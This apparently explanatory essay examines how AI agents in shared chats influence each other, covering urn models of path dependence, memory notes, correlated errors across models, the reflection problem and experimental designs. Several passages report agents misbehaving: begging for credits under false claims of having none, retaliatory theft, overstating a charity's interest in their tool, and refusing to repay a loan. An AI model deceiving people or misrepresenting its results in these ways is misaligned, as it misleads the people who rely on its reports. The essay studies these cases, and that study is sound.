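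For Claude, the difference is three acts by one agent. Kade, whose role was to take risks, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent named Flora burned Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none. The paper defines crimes as punches, thefts and arson, so Kade's threat doesn't count as one.

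Three acts are too few to show that Kade's rate changed. At its mixed-town rate, Kade would be expected to commit 1.33 violations in the all-Claude town (1,826 × 3/4,122). If violations occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.33), or about 26 percent. The other nine agents in the all-Claude town also committed none, which strengthens the contrast. But Kade's three acts were part of one quarrel, so they are closer to a single event.

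Akkil and colleagues ran each condition "several times", without giving the number, and report one representative run of each. They say the towns' overall outcomes were consistent across runs, though the figures varied, and they offer their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. The detailed evidence that other models changed Claude's conduct therefore comes from one episode in one run.

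That episode looks more like retaliation than a change of persona, and Akkil and colleagues call it retaliatory. If Kade had adopted its neighbors' habits, it would probably have stolen from other agents too, and kept doing so. Scarcity may also have played a part, because agents need credits to recharge their energy and die when it runs out. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because moving Kade to the mixed town changed its neighbors, how they treated it and the local economy all at once. Researchers could test them separately by adding a scripted arsonist to an all-Claude town, and by running a mixed town in which Kade reads about the fires but loses nothing. Kade's supply of credits would have to be the same in both.

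Grok changed much more, from 4.6 violations per 100 actions in the all-Grok town to 0.4 in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues say this is consistent with the more peaceful majority restraining it. But the agents in the all-Grok town began attacking and retaliating within hours and were all dead within four days, so the higher rate comes from a short feud. Grok also had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, which didn't include the conflict mediator, whose instructions are to provoke disagreement. A fairer test would compare agents with the same role over the same days.

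Agents on the same model also behaved very differently within the mixed town. Flora and Mira, both on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed three. (The paper puts Flora's fires at 28 in one place and 56 in another, so these totals are uncertain.)

Claude agents were more violent in the mixed town than in the all-Claude town, but less deceptive. In the all-Claude town, an audit of the credit records confirmed 18 cases of agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, the most in any town. It confirmed no deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed town. Both differences are probably noise. The 18 cases came from a handful of episodes, and two agents out of ten could be expected to account for about one episode.

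### Models that kept their character

Lovely, which lived among the same arsonists as Kade but broke no rules, is the clearest counterexample in the mixed town. On day 12 it published a statistical analysis of other agents' conduct, with four predictions to score later, and built a brick monument to the agents that had died. This matches its assigned role of preserving the town's history and acting as its conscience, so its persona held, whether because of Claude or because of the prompt.

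Some models also usually kept their roles in the negotiations. GPT-5 took on its partner's role in only 2 to 10 percent of sales conversations and GPT-4.1 in 5 to 13 percent, although both faced the same kinds of seller as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A susceptible model's behavior therefore doesn't reliably predict what another model would do in its place.

A persona can also stay distinct in a much larger group. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona joined a simulated world as its 51st member. It scored very differently from the others on personality tests throughout, although giving it another agent's memories moved its scores partway toward theirs.

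The authoritarian agent and Lovely each had a detailed written persona. In *Emergence World*, the software put each agent's role back into the prompt at every turn, so the role was never far back in the history. A bot whose system prompt contains little more than its name would be a harder test.

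## What does a long server history do to later replies?

Suppose the museum chat runs for a year and reaches 20,000 messages. The software sends each model only the latest 400. A bot that joins now will never read A's message saying that the museum closes at five, but it may still tell people to leave by five.

An old message can affect a new reply in three ways. It may still be in the context. Its content may survive in a summary or a stored note that the software adds to the context. Or someone may have quoted or imitated it in a later message that is still in the context.

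A model can't directly read messages that have left its context window. If the window holds 400 messages, message 1 has dropped out by the time a model writes message 402. Summaries and notes can last much longer. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* describes how Claude's apps ask Claude for a summary when a conversation is about to overload the context window, then replace the history with that summary. It also describes how Claude can write notes that the app adds at the start of the next conversation. If the summary contains a mistake, the model can't check it against the original messages, because it no longer receives them.

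Models can keep a false claim in the history indefinitely by quoting and imitating earlier messages, even without stored memory and after the claim's source has been cut off. For example, suppose each model reads the last 400 messages. If B gives a false closing time of five in message 300 and C repeats it in message 650, every model can read it until message 1,050, and another repetition before then keeps it visible for longer. A timetable that ends at five has the same effect as a repetition.

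### A server as an urn

The Pólya urn, a toy model from probability theory, illustrates how much an early message could matter, though it leaves out nearly everything about language. The urn holds balls of two colors. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. Here the balls are messages in a channel that starts with one ornate message and one plain one. Each new message copies the style of an earlier message picked at random.

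The first new message is ornate with probability 1/2. If it is, the next one is ornate with probability 2/3, because two of the three earlier messages are. After two new messages, the possible results are equally likely:

three ornate, one plain: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

two of each: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3

one ornate, three plain: 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3

The pattern continues at 100 messages, where every number of ornate ones from 1 to 99 has the same probability, 1/99. In the long run the share of ornate messages settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 1. *A Polya Contagion Model for Networks* (2017) gives the general result, in which the share converges to a random value from a Beta distribution, which is flat for this urn.

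Of 20 servers running the same models under the same rules, about eight would therefore end up more than 80 percent ornate or less than 20 percent. If each message were instead ornate with probability 1/2 regardless of the others, nearly all the servers would be between 47 and 53 percent after 1,000 messages. In the first case, where a server ends up depends on chance events, mostly early ones, which is called path dependence. If seven of the first ten messages are ornate, the final share will typically differ from 70 percent by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points if 700 of the first 1,000 are.

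Someone who arrives at message 1,000 sees a steady habit and may mistake it for the models' character. They can't detect the mistake from the log alone. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the probability of a sequence of draws from this urn depends only on how many draws there are of each color, not on their order. Copying therefore produces the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a process without copying in which chance fixes a rate at the start and every message then follows it independently. A second server would be more informative, because the rate would be the same there if it belonged to the models.

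### Adding a default

Models also have default behaviors that don't depend on the server history. In a simple process that includes both influences, each new message copies a random earlier one with probability c and follows the model's default with probability 1 − c. *Mixing times of step-reinforced random walks* (2026) traces this procedure to a 1955 algorithm by Simon.

Start with a single message, and define its influence as the difference it makes to the expected share of ornate messages whether message 1 is ornate or plain. Write S_n for the expected number of extra ornate messages among the first n. The next message copies one of these n with probability c, so it adds c × S_n/n:

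S_(n+1) = S_n × (1 + c/n)

Multiplying these factors together makes S_n grow roughly as n^c. The influence is S_n/n, which therefore fades roughly as n^−(1−c).

| Probability of copying, c | Influence after 10 messages | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With c = 0.9, about half of the influence remains after 1,000 messages and about a quarter after a million. This remaining fraction is also the average share of messages that trace back to message 1 through a chain of copies. In *Random Recursive Trees and the Elephant Random Walk*, Kürsten (2015) connects copying processes of this kind to random trees and calculates the average size of the cluster that contains the first step.

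For any c below 1, every server eventually approaches the models' default, but this can take a very long time. *Strong limit theorems for step-reinforced random walks* (2023) cites a proof that the behavior changes at c = 1/2. Below that value, chance differences between servers shrink with the number of messages n as 1/√n, the usual rate for independent data, but above it they shrink only as n^−(1−c). If the default is to be ornate half the time and c is 0.9, the share of ornate messages after 1,000 messages has a standard deviation between servers of 29 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for independent messages. After a million messages it is still 15, so averaging over a long log would not reveal the default.

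The value 0.9 is an assumption, and c probably differs between tone, claims and sums that a model can recompute. Models also read the whole context instead of picking one message from it.

### What a limited window changes

If each message can copy only from the latest 400, message 402 is the first whose writer can't read message 1. With c = 0.9, message 402 is still 51 percentage points more likely to be ornate if message 1 was ornate, because so many of the messages it can copy from were themselves copied from message 1, directly or through other messages. The difference then halves about every 1,300 messages. By message 10,000 it is below 1 point, whereas without the limit it would be 37.

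*A Finite Memory Interacting Pólya Contagion Network and its Approximating Dynamical Systems* (2020) studies urns of this type, in which each added ball disappears after a fixed number of steps. The ball can then no longer be drawn, but balls added because of it may still be in the urn.

A short window doesn't make a server neutral, though. If the models only copy, the window will eventually contain a single style by chance, and the models will no longer have the other one to copy. This happens sooner when the window is shorter.

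A stored note can also undo much of the window's effect, because it acts like a ball that never leaves the urn. With c = 0.9 and a window of 400, an ornate note that counts as much as one message permanently keeps the share about 2 points higher than a plain note would. If the note counts as much as 40 messages, the difference is 45 points.

### Instructions that fade

Experiments have measured some effects of history over much shorter spans. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. One copy might be told to reply in French and the other to respond with joy. To score a round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the chatbot answer again. A program then rated the answer, for example by the probability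 that it was in French.

In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it had never read. That looks like contagion, although the scoring may exaggerate it. For example, a program that rates English text for joy would probably give a French reply a low score. If a chatbot told to speak French went back to English, its score could rise even if its replies were no more joyful.

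Li and colleagues also tracked attention to the system prompt in one attention head of a smaller Llama model. It stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, it would have declined smoothly. When they artificially raised this attention, the chatbot kept to its instructions with less loss of performance than under two other remedies, one of which repeated the system prompt before each user message. More attention to the prompt evidently helps, but the fading could have another cause. Length also looks less important than it did in 2024, because the drift that Lu and colleagues measured depended on what the conversation was about.

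### Errors that breed errors

An arithmetic experiment most clearly separates the effect of a history's length from the effect of its content. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically count again in later turns.

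Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. They did worse as the number of wrong answers increased, even though the history stayed the same length. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors.

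Every turn brought a new addition problem, so the models weren't repeating one particular mistake. Document inference explains the errors better, because a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Sinha and colleagues describe the effect as a drift toward "a personality that makes errors".

Reasoning removed the effect, at least in Qwen3 models trained to think before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct result instead of the likely continuation. Asking other models to reason step by step didn't prevent the effect, and asking them to check their work only partly removed it. Removing older turns from the history helped.

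*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserted blocks of text disrupted a counter the model wrote down and read back at every step far more than they disrupted its processing of the current step. Information carried over from the history seems more fragile than what the model works out afresh. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models that go wrong in a conversation don't recover.

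This is only partly reassuring for group chats with reasoning models. A model can recalculate a sum, but it can't work out the museum's opening hours by reasoning. It would have to look them up, and it has little reason to when everyone in the channel has said five o'clock for a year. Style also has no correct value to recalculate, and in Tian's handoffs it was still shifted six turns later.

### Agents that trust their own notes

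The AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, provides the longest record of stored memory. Models from several companies each have a computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after about 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts a new session. Its prompt then contains instructions, its notes and recent events. The agent has to shorten the notes when they get too long. The notes carry over from one goal to the next.

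All three routes operate there. An agent that drops something from its notes may hear about it from another agent or find it in an old project. It can also ask a search tool, which has another model read the old transcript and answer.

In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich observed the Village from outside and found that repeated summarizing tends to keep conclusions and lose the doubts attached to them. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the agents, wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

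In one case, the agents had built a tool to help people find benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated, rejection. The agents treated it as a sign of interest and saved it to mention in all future outreach. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

A note can also preserve another model's view of events. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reconstructs a case from August 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed the currency of a prediction market site. On the morning before the loan was due, Opus was considering selling its positions at a loss to repay. That afternoon someone hacked its account, and users urged it to pay. An agent running on GLM-5.2, whose task was to look after the other agents' well-being, warned of a "coordinated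 3-party pressure campaign". Thirty-three minutes later, Opus changed a line in its memory to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it refused to repay even if someone gave it the full amount.

The timing supports floomf2653's view that GLM's description helped change Opus's mind. But Opus had just lost most of its money and was receiving demands from several people, so it might have hardened its position anyway. Testing this would require replaying the afternoon without GLM's messages.

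Agents sometimes trust a confident message in the chat over their own accurate notes. Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, describes commenting on Claude Opus 4.5's blog and getting a reply from Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mistakenly looked for the comment on its own blog and announced in the chat that it couldn't find it. Opus, also confused by the website's display, decided that it had imagined its reply and published a post about the supposed error.

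Agents also don't always follow the rules in their notes. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that may contain inaccuracies, reports that Opus 4.7 had stored a rule to check for its own earlier messages but still sent duplicates, and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves".

Observers picked these stories out of an enormous log and didn't count how often such events happened. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, calls such events existence proofs and describes a deeper problem. The Village normally has one instance of each model, with one memory, so an observer can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from its notes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors and came to expect that its next misclick would be a bug too. Tekofsky asks whether a new instance of Gemini without those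 notes would have developed the same expectation.

### Is a reset channel fresh?

Clearing a channel's history stops models from reading the old messages directly. But the notes may survive, and people still remember the jokes, quote old exchanges and know which questions used to get a good reply. Their writing may also have changed, since Blevins found that users adapt to ChatGPT.

In the urn model, two old messages are often enough to restore the old pattern. Suppose a channel that is 90 percent ornate restarts, and its members paste in two of the old messages, picked at random. There is an 81 percent chance that both are ornate, in which case pure copying keeps the channel ornate forever. There is an 18 percent chance of one of each, after which any final share of ornate messages is equally likely, and a 1 percent chance that both are plain, in which case the channel stays plain. The expected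 final share of ornate messages is still 90 percent.

Memory can preserve a correction too. By 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that an adversary was working against it through its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the other agents talked it out of this belief in nine minutes, with its history and notes intact. The correction was still in its memory a week later, although by then Gemini attributed its misclicks to bugs. Deleting the notes might also have removed the belief, but it would not have shown whether Gemini would form it again.

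The Village's organizers once came close to making a comparison when they added a second Opus 4.5 that ran in different software. They noticed no major difference in competence over four months. But they were testing the software, and both copies worked in the same Village, so even a close match in personality would have been weak evidence about the model.

A better test would start many empty channels with the same models and new members who had never seen the server, but without the stored notes. Some channels would then get the old notes back, others the old members, and others both. Each version needs several runs, because path dependence could produce either result in any single channel. If the models resume their old manner only in channels with the notes, the notes are causing it. The old members shouldn't know which channels have the notes, or they may start quoting them.

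## When models resemble each other, have they influenced each other?

Several bots in a newly emptied channel might all open with the same joke, even without any history or stored notes. If they start at the same moment, none of them can have picked it up from another. If they told the same joke in a busy channel, it would look like a clear case of contagion.

Economists call this difficulty the reflection problem, a name from Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). It arises when a researcher tries to infer from the behavior of a group's members whether the group's average behavior influences them. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski compared this to watching a person and a mirror image move together. The image might be causing the person's movements, the person might be causing the image's, or both might be responding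 to something else. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell which, however many people and mirrors they watched. Similarly, collecting more chat logs doesn't show whether the models in them influenced each other.

### Three reasons for behaving alike

An earlier version of the article, Manski (1991), uses the example of a teenager deciding whether to drop out of high school. The decision may depend on how many classmates drop out, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. It may depend on the classmates' social and economic backgrounds, regardless of what they decide, which is an exogenous effect. Or the students may behave alike only because they are similar people in similar conditions, which is a correlated effect.

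| Reason for behaving alike | In a school | In one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Members respond to each other's behavior | A student leaves because classmates leave | D writes in lower case because C does |
| Members respond to the group's make-up | A student leaves because of classmates' backgrounds | D writes casually because the member list names three teenagers |
| Members share traits or circumstances | All the students have the same bad teachers | C and D run on the same model or have the same system prompt |

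Only the first row shows contagion. In the second, D responds to a list of names and would do so even if nobody on the list had posted. Such labels do affect models. Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority less often when the prompt placed that majority in a different group.

A simplified form of Manski's equation shows why behavior alone can't separate the first reason from the third. Let m be the share of ornate messages in a channel and d the share that the models would write if they read no ornate ones. Let β be the strength of contagion, meaning how much a model's chance of writing ornately rises as the share it reads goes from 0 to 1. Once the channel has settled,

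m = d + βm, so m = d / (1 − β)

| Strength of contagion, β | Share without contagion, d | Share in the channel, m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The models have no effect on one another in the first channel, while contagion produces nine-tenths of the ornate messages in the last. An observer who knows only that 60 percent of the messages are ornate can't tell which channel they came from. *The Perils of Peer Effects* (Angrist, 2013) notes that people often interpret a correlation between individuals and their group's average as peer influence, and calls such estimates "vacuous" without other information about the individuals.

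Manski showed that researchers can't work out whose behavior people respond to from their behavior alone. Chat logs have an advantage over school records here, because the requests to each model show whose outputs it was given. But this only establishes that C *could* have influenced D. The two models may simply have answered the same question one after the other.

### Similar models in the same place

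Friends pose a further problem because people choose them. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts with the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Suppose Ian and his friend Joey both jump. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends because they both like roller coasters, and the same love of thrills may have led them both to jump. Or the bridge may have been collapsing.

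Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, can look like contagion. Suppose Joey and Ian are friends, and Joey jumps off a bridge. His jump is evidence that he seeks thrills and, because friends tend to be alike, that Ian does too. Thrill-seekers are more likely to jump, so Joey's jump predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data can't separate homophily from contagion unless the researcher has recorded the relevant traits or makes strong assumptions.

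One-sided friendships don't reliably show whether friends have influenced each other. Some researchers had hoped they would, because if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. In about 77 percent of them, the estimated influence of the named friend on the person who named them was still larger than the estimate in the other direction.

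On a chat server, people often choose which bots talk to each other. A member who enjoys mystical conversation might invite three bots already known for it into one thread, where a visitor would find all three talking mystically. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with social ties also tend to share an environment, which can affect them all. For bots, that environment includes the questions people post and any update to the underlying model.

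Contagion can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In a second simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people one of two fixed traits and a random choice between two colors, then had them copy their neighbors' colors. Neighbors usually had the same trait, so color soon became associated with trait, although the trait had no effect on the choice. The association also reversed within a single run. If bots on Claude models mostly talk in one channel and bots on base models in another, a fad in the first channel could look like a Claude trait.

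### What models share before they meet

Common causes can produce very specific matches. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at once, and 18 of them named a branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". Some may have picked up the name from others, because the agents in the game experiments shared a forum and a code repository. A writing workshop provides better evidence, because agents in different runs shared no conversation through which a title could spread. Several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they had no guidance on subject matter.

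Letting agents communicate also doesn't guarantee variety. Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, and although they could have discussed who would build what, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Google's text-unicorn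 and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. If these two models had answered in a shared channel, one would surely have seemed to be copying the other.

Other tasks show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs by twelve models often failed on the same inputs, and that failures were most correlated between programs written by the same model.

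Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. The average excess agreement was still about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Some of that may come from questions that are hard for every model, since the baseline assumes that whether one model gets a question wrong is unrelated to whether the other does.

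The excess was almost the same for pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts were closest in meaning (0.141) as for pairs whose answers were furthest apart (0.139). Two models that write similar stories therefore don't necessarily share mistakes, and an experimenter needs a separate baseline for each behavior.

### Time is a river

Models give similar answers even to open-ended requests, where they have far more room to differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 requests that each had more than one good answer. They scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 for the 25 models they describe in detail. Asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone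 with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they would score as more similar than unrelated answers even if their ideas had nothing in common. Among answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither study collected matched human answers, so it is unclear whether people's answers would be more varied.

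Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 models each write 50 metaphors about time. A language model labeled what each answer compared time to, and 80.5 percent mentioned a river. None of the models had read another's answer. Suppose that five bots in a channel each compare time to a river, and that each would do so alone 80.5 percent of the time. The chance of this without any contagion is

0.805⁵ = 0.34

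so it would happen about a third of the time. A pickpocket appeared in 16.4 percent of the answers, which makes five pickpockets a coincidence of about 1 in 8,400. But these rates are averages over 15 models. If the five bots run on whichever models like pickpockets most, the match may be unremarkable. The baseline has to come from the models in the channel.

Researchers are still unsure why different companies' models are so similar. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use the same data or train on text that other models wrote, but they didn't test either idea. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text and develop their models from common bases, either by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs.

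One model's text can reach another through training without any deliberate distillation. For example, a user publishes the first model's replies on a website, and a company collects them and trains its next model on them. Published logs of group chats could also teach later models how bots behave in them. This is influence, but it is already in the second model's weights when the two meet. A study of how models affect each other by reading each other's outputs would therefore count it as a common cause. Dates can sometimes rule it out, since a model can't have learned from one that first produced text after its own training ended.

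### The people behind the bots

People can make AI agents resemble each other by steering them or by choosing which outputs to show. Both happened on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out how much of this came from people. The agents' software woke them at regular intervals of at least four hours, so an agent acting alone should post fairly regularly, while a person who prompts an agent can do so at any time. Li measured the regularity of each account with the coefficient of variation:

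CoV = standard deviation of the times between posts / average time between posts

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent had a value below 0.5, which Li interprets as a sign that the account is autonomous, and 54.8 percent had a value above 1, which suggests human influence. The rest were unclear.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts, and the anti-human posts began with an account in the unclear range. None of the six came from a clearly regular account. One theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", had a simpler source in the platform's instruction file. The file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so thousands of them could use the phrase without having read one another.

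The percentages are rough because Li had no posts of known origin to check them against, and technical trouble may also make an agent's timing irregular. The main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing returned first, which would support the method, but elsewhere in the paper says that the regular agents did. The evidence that people could interfere is stronger. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that people could post as any agent.

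A human origin doesn't rule out contagion, because agents could still have spread an idea that a person planted. Li argues against contagion because about 91 percent of the viral material appeared in new posts instead of replies. But an agent can read a post and then repeat its idea in a new one. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) is more relevant because it found that direct interaction on Moltbook didn't make agents more alike. That is evidence against broad convergence, though a few phrases could still spread without making agents much more alike overall.

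Screenshots add another selection effect. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral Moltbook screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. Even genuine screenshots can mislead, because people share the conversations that contain striking coincidences. If such a coincidence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any one conversation, at least one of 1,000 independent conversations will contain it with probability 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent.

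### Running the same models apart

To isolate contagion, experimenters have to control what the models read. The most basic design runs the same models with and without contact and compares how often the behavior appears:

effect of contact = P(behavior | contact) − P(behavior | no contact)

If models show a trait clearly more often with contact than without it, over many runs, that is evidence of contagion. The three imaginary channels were all 60 percent ornate, but without contact their models would write ornately 60, 30 and 6 percent of the time. To test the branch name, Anthropic could start 30 agents with no shared forum or repository. If about 18 still chose "mvp-game-loop", contact wouldn't be needed to explain the match.

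Everything except contact between the models has to stay the same, including the system prompts and the people's messages. The messages are hard to keep the same because people respond to what the bots write. If one bot makes a joke about pirates, a person may ask all the other bots to talk like pirates. Scripting the human messages prevents this. The experimenter also has to close less obvious channels. When Anthropic removed all direct communication from a pricing game, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

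The comparison can't show which speaker or message caused the difference. Being in a group may also change how models write, whatever the others say, so the models without contact should read a history of similar length from other participants who don't show the behavior.

Shalizi and Thomas describe a related method for cases where nobody can rerun events. It compares Joey with a third person who resembles Ian as much as Joey does but can't influence Ian. On a server, the third person could be another bot like C, in a channel that D never reads. If D resembles C more than that bot, the excess is probably due to influence. The method depends on finding a bot that was as similar to D as C was to begin with.

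### Removing one speaker

If Joey's example makes Ian jump, then restraining Joey should make Ian less likely to jump. If they only share a love of thrills, restraining Joey should make no difference. The equivalent test in a chat is to rerun the conversation many times from just before C first spoke, both with and without C. If the others write in lower case less often in the reruns without C, then C's presence was part of the cause. The reruns need to start that early because deleting C's messages just before D replies would leave in place any influence C had already had on D through A and B.

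But C's messages also contain plans and questions, so removing them changes what the other models talk about. A fairer comparison would restate C's messages in plain, properly capitalized English. If the other models then stop writing in lower case, C's style was responsible.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If B also writes in lower case, B's messages may be enough to keep D doing so after C is removed, even though C may have influenced D in the original conversation. The experimenter would have to remove B and C separately and then together.

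### Planting something strange

The river metaphors were hard to interpret because models produce them anyway. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a habit that no model shows unprompted. For example, the software could add a compass direction to the end of each of C's messages, such as "Lunch first, then the museum. North-northwest."

If D starts to end its messages the same way, a common cause is a poor explanation, as long as D never does this without contact. If it doesn't happen in 300 separate runs without contact, the true rate is probably below about 1 percent. The design is even stronger if the software picks the habit at random for each run, such as ending with a compass direction, a chess move or the name of a metal. If D's habit then matches C's, D must have got it from the conversation, directly or through another participant.

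Software, rather than another model, should add the habit, because when Tian had models edit replies to match a given style, the edits drifted toward the models' own styles.

A planted habit can't show how strongly ordinary styles spread. It could exaggerate the effect, because D might treat the compass directions as a rule of the chat and follow it deliberately. It could also understate the effect, since in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, ten peers that all used the same word had no effect when the model had never written that word and its meaning was far from that of the model's usual choice.

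### Choosing at random who reads whom

Manski counts experiments that randomly assign people to groups as one of the main sources of evidence on social influence. With models, software can randomize which individual messages each one reads. Suppose 12 bots answer a question, and each then reads four randomly chosen answers from the others and answers again. If the bots' new answers resemble the answers they read more than the ones they didn't, the difference is evidence of contagion.

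All 12 bots are on the same server and answer the same question on the same afternoon, so none of these factors can explain the difference. Similar bots also can't select each other, because the software determines which bot reads which.

After the first round, the comparison becomes less clear. D may have read B, which had read C, and D would then resemble C without having been assigned to read it. The experiment would therefore underestimate contagion. The first round doesn't have this problem, but it can't measure influence that builds up over a long conversation.

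Random assignment also doesn't separate the effect of what C writes from the effect of who C appears to be. D might respond to C's name, or to a label that says C runs on a more capable model. The software can test this by shuffling the names independently of the messages. If D moves toward the text it reads whatever name appears beside it, the text is causing the change. If D moves only when the name is C's, the name matters too.

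## How many independent observations does a group chat contain?

The experiment with 12 bots produces 24 answers, because each bot answers once before reading the others' answers and once after. Only the first 12 are separate draws, because each later answer may depend on the answers its bot has just read.

An observer of a group chat records individual messages, but each message may not count as a separate piece of evidence. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) calls a single response the unit of observation. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that a researcher samples or manipulates independently. When a researcher runs one model many times, the experimental unit is the session, because its responses share a history. By the same reasoning, the independent unit in a group chat is the whole conversation, however many models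 take part.

Suppose an ecologist warms one pond, leaves another cold and measures 500 snails in each. The snails in the warm pond also share its food and parasites, so a difference between the ponds may have nothing to do with heat. The ecologist has 1,000 snails but only one warm pond. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) called this pseudoreplication, which he defined as using inferential statistics to test a treatment that was applied only once or whose repetitions aren't statistically independent. He found it in 27 percent of 176 experimental studies published since 1960, and in 48 percent of those that used inferential statistics.

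The mistake is even easier to make with simulated data, which take almost no effort to collect. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million packets crossing a network and reports a tiny margin of error. If all the packets come from one run, the researcher has observed one experimental unit a million times. Krishnamachari advises reducing each run to one number, such as its average delay, and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

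### What 1,000 messages are worth

How much the extra messages add depends on how alike the messages on one server are. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this:

ρ = variance between servers / (variance between servers + variance within servers)

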